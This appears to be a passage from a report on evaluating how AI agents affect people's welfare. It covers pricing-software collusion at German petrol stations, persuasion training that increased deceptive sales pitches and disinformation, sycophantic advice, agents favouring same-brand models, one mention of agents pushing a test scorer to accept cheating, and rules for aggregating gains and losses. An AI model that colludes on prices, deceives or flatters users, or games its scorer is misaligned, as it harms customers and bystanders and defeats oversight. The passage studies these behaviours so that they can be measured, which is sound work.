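The buyers in all these simulations are formulas or programs, so no person overpaid. The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where prices are public and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, which are what is left of the price after the cost of the fuel. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title.

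Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other. By this test, about 20 per cent of stations adopted the software, mostly around the middle of 2017, when it was coming onto the market.

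Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect local demand to grow. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used this share because headquarters sometimes help stations pay for new technology, for reasons unrelated to any one station's prospects. This works only if a brand's wider adoption doesn't change a station's margin other than by making that station more likely to adopt.

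On this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, or 1.5 cents a litre for a station that had earned 10 cents. Margins didn't rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because an earlier working paper by Assad estimated increases of 9 per cent in markets with competition and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted.

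The pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits an innocent explanation, such as software that predicts more accurately when drivers will pay more. Better prediction would also raise margins at a station with no competitors or one that adopted the software alone. Clark and Ershov add that after all the stations in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Stations that expect competitors to match their price cuts immediately have little reason to cut prices.

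The study can't show what the software was doing internally, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. Drivers lost money whether or not the companies intended it. The study doesn't measure individual drivers' welfare, so it can't distinguish someone who barely notices the extra cent from someone who drives two hours a day to a badly paid job.

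Petrol pricing software was an early case. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Messages tuned to win

Profit does not measure buyers' welfare. A seller could instead reward an agent whenever a customer chooses its product, so that the reward at least reflects the customer's own judgment. But customers base that judgment partly on what the agent tells them.

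In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive while staying true to the source. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by gpt-4o-mini, read two competing messages and chose one. The characters include a girl from Kansas who needs to get back to her aunt and uncle and a washed-up actor from a space series, so they are not a representative sample of shoppers.

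El and Zou used two training methods. In one, they took the message most of the audience preferred out of two and trained the model to produce more like it. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and articles. A separate model, gpt-4o, judged whether messages were deceptive.

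The table shows the text feedback results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 per cent the trained model scored against its original version. The last two columns give the share of messages that gpt-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Gain in success (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
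|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Both success and deception rose in five of the six rows. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the results look starker because it reports relative increases and sometimes combines figures from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the Llama model trained without text feedback, where deception rose by 5.7 per cent. The abstract's social media figures, including a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, come from a single run.

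El and Zou tested on 1,024 products. In the sales task, the number of flagged pitches from Llama rose from about 23 to about 27. When they repeated the judging three times on the untrained model's pitches, the share flagged varied between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent, so a difference of three or four pitches could be noise. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 flagged posts to 49, is much too large to be noise.

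The disinformation test also checks only whether a message contains numbers that aren't in the source, so an accurate figure from elsewhere fails and a false claim without numbers passes. El and Zou checked the judge, gpt-4o, by hand on 20 messages for each of their five tests. Its labels matched the human ones on 18 of the 20 for four tests and on 16 for the other. In the misrepresentation test, it flagged none of ten honest pitches, but ten is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, which would be about as high as the total share of sales pitches flagged. False alarms would probably affect the results before and after training in similar ways, so they cast more doubt on how common deception is than on whether it rose.

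To find out whether the gain in sales was real, El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to paid participants. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to what the simulated audience had predicted. That supports the reward score as a measure of persuasion. It doesn't show that anyone would have been happier with the product, since nobody bought anything and the participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. (The 925 choices also came from just 38 people, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 925 separate people.)

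Deception can't explain most of the gain in success either. The share of the Llama model's sales pitches flagged as deceptive rose by only about 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from a 50 per cent chance of success to certain success, the success rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, and it rose by 5.93. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a more appealing style. The false claims seem to be a by-product that the reward did not discourage.

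In these cases, the reward does not track the welfare of the party it represents. A customer's choice between two sales pitches is evidence of what the customer wants if both pitches are honest, but it may not be if the choice is based on an invented detail, such as a silicone watch case when the product description mentions no silicone. Training makes the problem worse by favouring whichever pitches win.

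In this design the audience always chooses one of the two messages, so one seller's gain is the other's loss. If both sellers used the same trained model, each would return to a 50 per cent success rate and make no extra sales. Customers would still be reading more false claims than before, which the success rates would not show.

The results are inconsistent, which is the best argument against a general conclusion. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales then rose by an average of 18.0 per cent and populist language by 19.3 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm,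 and suggest that real users might catch some fabrications and punish them. On their evidence, training for success doesn't reliably make messages more deceptive, but it can make them much more deceptive without any sign of this in the success rate.

### Advice that leaves out the other person

Developers also train language models on how satisfied users are with the answers. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel can say whether the answer was good, but the person they quarrelled with can't, and usually doesn't know the conversation took place.

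In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared people who used sycophantic models, which tend to flatter users and take their side, with people who used less sycophantic ones. Participants who used a sycophantic model rated its answers higher for quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have chosen that model. But these participants were also less willing to take steps to repair an interpersonal conflict.

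Cheng and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that the sycophantic model's advice was significantly less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This suggests a plausible mechanism, since users who hear little about the other person may think less about them when deciding what to do. The effects weren't confined to vulnerable people or to those who knew little about technology.

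Nobody asked the other people in these conflicts how they fared. The study measured users' willingness to make amends, which is at best a proxy for whether they made them, and some users may have been right to refuse. Somebody whose flatmate has been stealing from them doesn't owe the flatmate an apology, and if a model persuades them of that, they may be better off. But a model that sides with users whatever they have done gives the same encouragement to the flatmate who stole. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart by looking at a high rating. They would need to know something about what had happened and, ideally, hear from both people.

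Hearing from both people wouldn't be enough if each only rated their own assistant. Suppose both flatmates ask for advice, each is told that the other is to blame, and both give full marks. The total rating is then as high as it can be, but neither apologises and one of them moves out. In the original case, the absent person had no rating. Here both people have one, but it measures how much they liked the advice, not how things turned out for them.

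### Signs an evaluator can look for

The attack on Hugging Face also involved agents pursuing a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, link the attack to efforts to make a test's scorer accept cheating.

The simplest warning sign is reward rising along with complaints, prices or losses outside the group the reward covers. Prices and complaints can also rise for other reasons. Petrol prices go up when crude oil does, so Assad and colleagues used margins rather than prices. Complaints go up when a business grows, so complaints per thousand sales are more informative than the total.

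Evaluators can also check who gains when only some parties adopt an agent. Software that cuts waste or forecasts demand should help a firm whether or not its rivals use it. If the gain appears only once all the rivals have adopted, as it did in small German petrol markets, the gain may come from customers. A company that introduces agents a few shops or towns at a time produces the data for this comparison with little extra work.

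In a simulation, evaluators can make the agents short-sighted, as Calvano and colleagues did, or vary a sentence in their instructions, as Fish and colleagues did, and see whether profits stay high. A large drop in profit and price suggests that the agents had been avoiding competition. Finding no punishment for price cuts does not rule this out, because *Learning to Charge More* shows that prices can stay high without it. For agents that compete for customers or votes, a useful test is to run the trained agent against a copy of itself. Each copy will succeed about 50 per cent of the time, so any increase in false claims that remains harms the audience without benefiting either competitor.

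Agents' writing can suggest that people may be harmed before anyone has measured outcomes. Pricing agents' notes may mention wanting to avoid price wars, and advice to someone in a quarrel may stop mentioning the other person. Neither proves that anyone is worse off, but an evaluator can search thousands of transcripts for such changes in an afternoon and then decide where to collect data from people.

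As in the gym case, a lack of complaints is little evidence that people were unharmed. The German drivers could see the price at the pump, but not what it would have been without the software, and few people would write to a regulator about 1.5 cents a litre.

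## Deciding whose welfare counts and how gains and losses are added

In the German petrol markets where every station adopted pricing software, drivers lost money and stations gained it. Prices alone can't show whether people were worse off overall. The answer depends on whether the stations' gains count, what the stations would have charged otherwise, and whether a euro matters as much to a station's owner as to a driver.

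Anyone who measures agents' effects on people faces similar decisions and should make them before collecting data. An evaluator who has seen the results can often find a set of choices that gives the answer they wanted.

### Finding the affected parties

A practical way to find affected parties is to list everything the agents can change and ask who depends on it. It helps to consider resources, messages and decisions separately. The table does this for the earlier delivery example, in which two companies' agents gain \$70 a day by sending vans down a residential street and cost each of its 20 households \$5.

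| What the agents can change | Who depends on it |
|---|---|
| Resource: space on the residential street | Households, cyclists, children who play outside |
| Resource: space on the main road | Residents there, who get fewer vans |
| Message: delivery time sent to a customer | Customers who stay at home for a parcel |
| Message: timetable sent to the other company's agent | The other company and its drivers |
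| Decision: order of the stops | Drivers, who may lose a break, and customers at the end of the route |

The original example included only the companies and the households, 22 parties in total. A real version would include more parties, and some, such as the main road's residents, might gain.

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that picks songs or products for users, have nearly always judged these systems by how well they serve the user. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) propose also considering people upstream and downstream of a recommendation, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when somebody plays another artist's recording of the song, or children who read a book recommended to their teacher. They also include the providers of the items, the organisation that runs the system, and third parties who never interact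 with it but have an interest in it or feel its effects.

Burke and colleagues suggest finding these people by starting with the organisation that runs the system, then interviewing users and providers and asking who else is involved. Interviewers can stop when they hear no new values, goals or uses. This works well for people linked to the system through a chain of business relationships. It is less reliable for the households, because the delivery companies may not think of them and the companies' customers don't know which route the van took. Interviewers therefore also need a list of what the agents can change.

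AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out an EU rule that will require public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It doesn't have to cover benefits or say how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. A delivery company's route planner would probably fall outside the rule.

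*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies to organisations of any kind and covers both benefits and harms. It has separate clauses for "directly affected" parties and "other relevant" ones. ISO also recommends updating the assessment throughout the system's life, which makes sense for agents because a new tool or permission can give them new ways to affect people.

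An assessment of one organisation's system can miss effects that arise only when several systems interact. *Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, describes research by Gradwohl and colleagues on lenders that compete for the same borrowers. Each lender's software passes a common fairness test, which requires that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval whatever group they belong to, but the market as a whole can fail a similar test.

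In a hypothetical market, two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in group A and half of those in group B, and everyone applies to both. In group A, the lenders approve the same people, so half of the creditworthy applicants get an offer. In group B, the lenders' decisions are independent, so three quarters get at least one offer. Both lenders could file accurate assessments under Article 27 without reporting this gap. To find it, an evaluator has to follow each applicant across all the lenders instead of checking each lender's decisions separately.

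### Who has standing

After listing the affected parties, analysts still have to decide whose gains and losses should count. In cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to compare a project's advantages and disadvantages in money, a party has "standing" if its gains and losses count. Whittington and MacRae (1986) introduced the term in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* and described several ways to have standing. People can take part in the decision themselves, or analysts can count their preferences. If people can't express preferences, such as a baby woken by the vans, analysts can count their welfare instead. People can also have a representative they did not choose, such as a residents' association.

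Standing, or whose welfare counts, can greatly change a result. According to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022), the first Trump administration's estimate of the harm from climate change was about a tenth of the Obama administration's, mainly because it counted only effects inside the United States. An AI agent's users and the people it affects may also live in different countries, so a company that counted only people in its home market could leave out most of the harm.

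In *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) consider who counts and what counts, as well as where people live. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, uses gains from crime as an example of the question of what counts, and adds a question about the time period. The question of what counts also arises with the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market. Compared with competition, the sellers gained about 19 and the buyers lost about 26, so society lost about 7. If the extra profit came from illegal collusion, someone could reasonably argue that it shouldn't count, and the loss would be about 26.

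Dobes notes in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts often skip the crucial step of deciding whose welfare counts. A sensible precaution is to measure the effects on everyone first, then state whom the total leaves out and why, so that readers who disagree can add those people back in.

### AI systems as possible affected parties

Whittington and MacRae listed nonhuman entities among the hard cases in 1986. In a multi-agent evaluation, the agents might be affected parties too. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) summarises the disagreement among researchers. Some see a realistic possibility that near-future AI systems will be conscious, or will be agents in a robust enough sense to have interests. Others argue that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, or that language models lack the neural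 features associated with it.

An impartial evaluator would not exclude AI systems for being software or include them for writing as if they had feelings. A high return is also not evidence that an agent's welfare is high.

Cassel and colleagues studied the separate question of how models treat one another. They put five models into seven work settings. In one, a model running jobs on a shared server had just enough capacity to meet its deadline when a second agent arrived. The second agent could make no progress unless the model gave up some of its places in the queue. In another, a model managed a second agent whose work attracted hostile comments, and could comfort the agent or report the reviewer. Across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted in a way consistent with concern for the other agent 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the other four models.

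These figures don't show that any of the models has welfare. Cassel and colleagues say they lack strong evidence that concern for the other agent caused the behaviour, and that they borrowed human ideas about what is good or bad for a model. Low figures wouldn't have shown that models lack welfare either, since people who ignore each other still have welfare.

An AI agent can affect people by favouring other agents labelled as the same model. In a resource-sharing setting, Claude Opus 4.8 shared 51 per cent of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time with another copy of itself labelled as GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues point out that if a lender's agent behaved like this, customers would get worse terms because of the brand of agent they used. Evaluators can check for this by recording which model each person's agent runs on.

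Evaluators should report effects on the AI systems themselves separately and leave them out of the main total. Nobody can yet estimate the size of these effects, or even say whether they are good or bad. Nobody knows how to count the parties either. If one person's task runs on a thousand subagents, an evaluator could count a thousand parties, one or none, and a guess about the welfare of a thousand subagents could outweigh the effects on all the people in the study. But leaving AI systems out of the total is also an assumption, so the report should state it.

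### Choosing a baseline

Evaluators most often measure the agents' effects against one of four baselines: nobody does the agents' work, people do it, the previous software does it, or everything stays as it was just before a particular action.

The choice can change the sign of a result. Suppose that vans keep to the main road if nobody plans their routes, but that the delivery companies' human planners were already sending them down the residential street before the agents arrived. The planners did this clumsily and at busier times, which gained the companies \$30 a day and cost each household \$7.

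| Daily effect of the agents, compared with | Companies | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route planning | +\$70 | −\$100 | −\$30 |
| Human planners | +\$40 | +\$40 | +\$80 |

Both rows are correct. A council considering closing the street to through traffic needs the first, because it wants to know how the vans affect the neighbourhood. If the companies will use the street anyway and are only deciding whether to go back to human planners, they need the second. A company that published only the second could truthfully say that its agents had made the street quieter, but readers might not realise that every household was still worse off than with no vans.

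Using the previous system as the baseline makes this more likely, because the baseline changes with every upgrade. A company could report five improvements in a row while the households remained worse off than they were before the first version.

The state just before an action is the easiest baseline to use in a simulation, since the environment has usually recorded it. It works well for finding the step where something went wrong, but it ignores what would have happened anyway. If a member loses a place on a gym's waiting list and the class is then cancelled, this baseline still counts a loss, even though the member would have missed the class regardless. The baseline can also make an agent look good for repairing its own damage. If the agent in Melbourne had put the removed member back, that action would have counted as a benefit, so an evaluator using this baseline would have to count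 the removal too.

With several agents, evaluators also have to decide how many to remove for the comparison. Suppose each of 20 households loses \$4 a day if one company uses the street and \$5 if both do, because the first vans of the morning do most of the harm. Removing either company's agent alone saves the households a total of \$20 a day, so each company could claim to be responsible for only \$20. Removing both saves \$100. Removing one agent is the right comparison for a company deciding what to do on its own, but adding the two results gives \$40 and misses most of the harm.

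### Rules for combining gains and losses

Evaluators can combine the effects $\Delta W_j$ on each of $n$ parties in several ways. Some rules use these changes in welfare, while others use the welfare levels $W_j$ that people end up with.

- The sum is $\sum_{j} \Delta W_j$. It treats a gain to one party as making up for an equal loss to another.
- The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \Delta W_j$. It agrees with the sum about whether an effect is good or bad, but it shrinks if the list includes many people who were barely affected.
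- The worst-off rule prefers whichever outcome has the higher $\min_j W_j$. The worst-off party isn't necessarily the one that lost most, so changes alone aren't enough to apply it.
- The Gini coefficient is $\frac{\sum_j \sum_k |W_j - W_k|}{2n^2\bar{W}}$, where $\bar{W}$ is the mean level of welfare. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one party among many has everything.
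- Priority weights give the total $\sum_j w_j \Delta W_j$, with a larger $w_j$ for parties who are worse off to begin with.
- The Pareto test requires $\Delta W_j \ge 0$ for every party and a gain for at least one.
- The compensation test, which economists also call the Kaldor–Hicks test, asks whether the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off and still keep something. If the effects are in money and payments cost nothing to make, this is the same as asking whether the sum is positive.
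- A floor requires $\Delta W_j \ge -b$ for every party, where $b$ is the largest loss that the evaluators will accept.

The next table applies most of these to the original delivery example, where the baseline is the main road, and to a version in which each household loses \$2 instead of \$5. It assumes that dollars measure welfare and that a household is the worst-off party both before and after.

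| Rule | Each household loses \$5 | Each household loses \$2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −\$30 | +\$30 |
| Mean | −\$1.36 | +\$1.36 |
| Worst-off party | \$5 worse off | \$2 worse off |
| Weighted sum, households count double | −\$130 | −\$10 |
| Pareto test | fails | fails |
| Compensation test | fails | passes |
| Floor of \$3 | fails | passes |

The table leaves out the Gini coefficient, which requires levels rather than gains and losses. Applying the formula to the gains and losses gives −2.44 in one case and 2.26 in the other, but the coefficient must lie between 0 and 1 when all amounts are non-negative. Even with the right data, the coefficient doesn't measure how well off people are, so it would improve if the companies lost money and nobody gained any.

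At a loss of \$5 per household, every rule in the table counts against the new route. At \$2, the rules give different results. The sum is positive and the route passes the compensation test, but 20 of the 22 parties are still worse off. The companies could give each household \$2 a day and still have \$30 left between them, and the route would then also pass the Pareto test. If they keep the money, the households each lose \$2 a day, and the test shows only that the companies could have compensated them. An evaluator who reports that agents passed a compensation test should therefore say whether anyone received compensation.

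The total also depends on the weights. In the \$2 version, the weighted total becomes negative once a dollar to a household counts for more than 1.75 times as much as a dollar to a company. Readers may well disagree about whether a household's dollar should count for that much more.

A group's average can also hide one large loss. Suppose 19 of the households lose \$1 a day each and the twentieth, where somebody works nights and sleeps during the deliveries, loses \$21. The average loss is still \$2 and the sum is still +\$30, but the route now breaks the floor of \$3. Burke and colleagues raise the same concern about recommender systems and suggest evaluating them for the whole population, for subgroups and for individuals.

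A minimum standard or other constraint protects people only if somebody sets it for their sake. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that may offer only items with a predicted rating above a threshold. Its designers set the threshold at 4.5 because that maximised profit. When it was lower, users rejected too many poor recommendations. Although the threshold resembles a minimum standard for users, their interests affected it only as far as they affected sales.

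Evaluators who don't want to set weights themselves can show people pairs of results, ask which is better overall, and work out the weights from the answers. Burke and colleagues suggest asking experts in the field. The weights will reflect the values of whoever was asked, so a panel of logistics managers might not suit a study of a residential street.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

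Most of these rules assume that evaluators can compare different people's welfare, but people's choices don't provide enough information to do so. If the numbers $W_j$ describe all of person $j$'s choices, including choices between gambles, then so do the numbers $a_jW_j + b_j$ for any positive $a_j$ and any $b_j$. Yet changing $a_j$ can change which outcome has the larger sum, as multiplying one agent's rewards by ten did earlier.

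The rules differ in how much comparison they require. The sum, the mean and priority weights require comparing the size of changes, such as whether the nurse who works nights loses more than the company gains. The worst-off rule requires comparing levels, to establish who is worse off than whom. The Gini coefficient requires both kinds of comparison and a meaningful zero, while the Pareto test requires neither kind.

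Evaluators often use money as the shared unit, as in the delivery example. This lets them add gains and losses, but what somebody would pay to avoid a nuisance depends on how much money they have. The nurse and a wealthy neighbour might both pay \$5 a day for quiet, even though the nurse is losing sleep and the neighbour merely dislikes vans. Priority weights can correct for this if evaluators know people's incomes.

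Another reply is that people compare each other's welfare all the time, often with good reason. Few would doubt that a week of broken sleep is worse for the nurse than a slightly slower van is for its owner. These judgements depend on what humans have in common, so they are more reliable for large differences between people in familiar situations than for small differences between strangers.

Evaluators can rescale each person's welfare so that their worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1. This stops anyone from having extra influence because their welfare scores are larger. But it also gives someone who barely cares about the outcome as much influence as someone whose job depends on it.

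Some researchers justify adding up individual utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Harsanyi showed that if a society's preferences follow the standard rules for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must amount to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so evaluators still have to decide how much each person's utility counts.

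Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they can exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's choices between responses. They prove that if the pooled data reflect how strong people's preferences are, each person gets a better result by overstating theirs. A survey of the households would have a similar weakness if they knew that reporting a larger loss would keep the vans away.

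### Floors and participation externalities

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated what happens to each person under different rules, using real people's choices. Their data covered kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, responses from language models, and trolley problems, where somebody has to choose which of two groups to save. They described each option by a list of features, such as how long a kidney patient had waited, and estimated how much person $j$ values each feature, $\theta_j$. An AI model's decisions then have an impact $\psi$, which gives the average amount of each feature that the decisions deliver, compared with choosing at random. The person's welfare is

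$$U_j = \theta_j^\top \psi$$

which multiplies the amount of each feature by how much the person values it and adds up the results. A floor $b_j$ for each person turns the choice of a model into this problem:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \sum_j w_j\,\theta_j^\top \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_j^\top \psi \ge b_j \ \text{for every } j$$

The solution also maximises an ordinary weighted total in which person $j$ has the weight $w_j + \eta_j$. The extra weight $\eta_j$ is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. A floor is therefore closely related to priority weights, except that evaluators choose the protection and then calculate the weights that provide it. One version of the floor limits each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. This requires no comparison between people, because it measures each person's loss on their own scale.

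Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 people on language model responses. They first tried three methods that set no floor on each person's welfare: maximising total welfare, standard RLHF, and letting a randomly chosen person decide. All three left some people worse off than random choice would have. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but mean welfare dropped, and higher floors reduced it further.

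To find out where this cost came from, they calculated participation externalities. The externality of person $k$ on person $j$ is the change in $j$'s welfare from including $k$:

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = U_j(\text{with } k) - U_j(\text{without } k)$$

The losses from the floors came from including a small number of people. To keep them above the minimum, the model had to move away from what most people wanted, which made everyone else worse off. That isn't a reason to exclude them, since the floor exists to protect them. But it does show who loses from the protection, which a fall in the mean does not.

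Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much everyone else may lose from accommodating any one person. This limit gives relatively less weight to people whose preferences impose large losses on others when accommodated, while a floor gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. These may be the same people, so evaluators who want to "limit harm" need to say whether they mean the harm each person suffers or the harm that accommodating each person does to others.

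The estimates of individual externalities are quite uncertain. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated them twice, from random halves of each person's answers, the two sets correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation but only 0.39 for language model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. The evidence that floors cause a loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular person is responsible for it.

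The size of $\theta_j$ is also a doubtful measure of how much somebody cares. The statistical method infers stronger preferences from more consistent choices, so a careful participant can appear to have more at stake than a tired one. People who are affected by the model's decisions but never supplied choices have no $\theta_j$, so the calculation leaves them without a floor.

The study concerns one model that serves many people, but its method of comparison also works for several agents. An evaluator can run a simulation with and without one person's agent and record the change for everyone else, including people who have no agent. In the delivery example with losses of \$4 and \$5, this comparison would show that the second company's agent has an externality of −\$1 on each household.

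### Results for each party before the total

Evaluators should publish the effect on each party before they publish any total. Readers can calculate every change-based result in the earlier table if they know that the companies gained \$40 and \$30 and that 20 households lost \$2 each. They can't recover those individual effects from the total of +\$30, and if they see only that total, they might reasonably assume that most people gained.

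Separate results also help readers who disagree about standing. They can remove profits from collusion if they think those shouldn't count, or look for effects abroad if they think those should. Reporting results separately makes errors easier to find too. If a resident says that \$2 is far too low for a street with a night worker on it, a reader can change that number and see whether the conclusion still holds. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a textbook chapter, similarly describes social cost-benefit analysis as accounting for all impacts and identifying who gains and who loses.

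For the \$2 version of the delivery example, the results might look like this:

| Party | Number | Effect per day, compared with no route planning |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 1 | +\$40 |
| Second company | 1 | +\$30 |
| Households on the street | 20 | −\$2 each on average; largest loss \$21 |
| Residents of the main road | about 60 | not measured, probably a small gain |
| Drivers | 9 | not measured |
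| AI agents | 2 | unknown whether they have welfare |

The lines without a number matter because the total counts an unmeasured party's gains and losses as zero. Here, the total would double if each of the 60 or so residents of the main road gained just 50 cents a day.

Publishing separate results has drawbacks. A line about a single household can reveal who lives there, so evaluators may have to merge small groups, which can hide the large individual losses that a floor is meant to catch. They can reduce the problem by reporting the largest loss without saying whose it was. A long table also makes it easy for a company to quote only the result most favorable to it.

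Sometimes somebody has to decide whether the vans may use the street, and for that they need a rule as well as the table. Burke and colleagues accept that separate scores are enough for some purposes, but that choosing between two systems may take a single overall measure. If evaluators write down the rule, its weights and any floor before they see the results, and publish them next to the table, readers can check that nobody picked the rule to suit the answer.

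## Choosing a measure of a person's welfare

The delivery example assumed that each household lost \$5 or \$2 a day. On a real street, someone would have to measure that loss. They could ask residents how much they would pay for quiet or how well they slept, or count the mornings when a van blocked a driveway. These measures may give conflicting results, and which one to use depends partly on what welfare is.

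### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

Hedonists think a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Jeremy Bentham thought an experience mattered more the longer it lasted and the more intense it was. If hedonism is true, the obvious way to measure welfare is to ask people how they feel, preferably more than once. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give someone a lifetime of wonderful experiences, such as the feeling of writing a great novel, without their actually writing one. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only to feel as if they had done them. Hedonists can reply that this reaction is mistaken.

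On desire theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Someone in the experience machine who wanted to write a novel hasn't got what they wanted, because they haven't written one. Economists came to favour this view because pleasure is hard to measure and harder still to compare between people, while choices are visible and money provides a scale. But people also want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay because he doesn't know what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. The same problem arises when an agent decides what its principal sees. If an agent shortlists three of the forty flights on sale, the traveller's choice shows only a preference among those three.

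Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These theories support measuring people's circumstances, such as their health. Critics find the theories elitist because other people draw up the list. A hybrid version addresses this objection by counting such goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

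Evaluators can often avoid choosing between the theories, because the theories often agree. All of them count a broken leg as bad for a person, since it hurts, nobody wants one, and it damages health. They differ most over losses that the person never notices. Suppose an agent overcharges a woman by \$3 and she never finds out. On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wanted to keep the money. On hedonism, she is worse off only if the \$3 would have made some difference to how she felt. People who leave their agents to deal with one another don't watch what happens, so they may suffer many such losses.

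### Money

Like the consumers in the pricing simulations, sellers have a surplus, which is the price minus the least they would have accepted. Suppose someone would sell a bike for \$30 or more and someone else would pay up to \$80 for it. If their agents agree on \$65, the seller's surplus is \$35 and the buyer's is \$15. At \$38, the seller's surplus is only \$8 and the buyer's is \$42. The total is \$50 in both cases, so the price affects only how the surplus is divided.

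Apart from the price, this calculation needs the buyer's and seller's limits, which only they know. Evaluators may be able to get the principal's limit from the agent's instructions. Counterparties have a reason to hide theirs, because a seller who admits they would accept \$30 will probably be offered \$30.

Bystanders haven't bought or sold anything, so evaluators have no price to use for them. Evaluators can ask them for their willingness to pay, the most they would give to avoid the effect, or their willingness to accept, the least they would take to put up with it. The two amounts can differ widely. If the member the agent removed from the gym's waiting list had \$20 left until payday, she might pay \$5 to get her place back but want \$60 to give it up.

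Evaluators who ask what she would pay for the place assume she has to buy it, while those who ask what she would accept to give it up assume it is already hers. She was reportedly first on the list, so willingness to accept seems fairer here. In other cases, such as vans on a public street, evaluators should report both figures because people may disagree about who is entitled to what. Both figures also depend on how much money a person has, as the earlier comparison of the nurse and her wealthy neighbour showed.

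### What people report

The simplest self-report is a satisfaction rating. Negotiation researchers have developed a more detailed questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which experts sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship with the other side. The questionnaire has four questions on each group.

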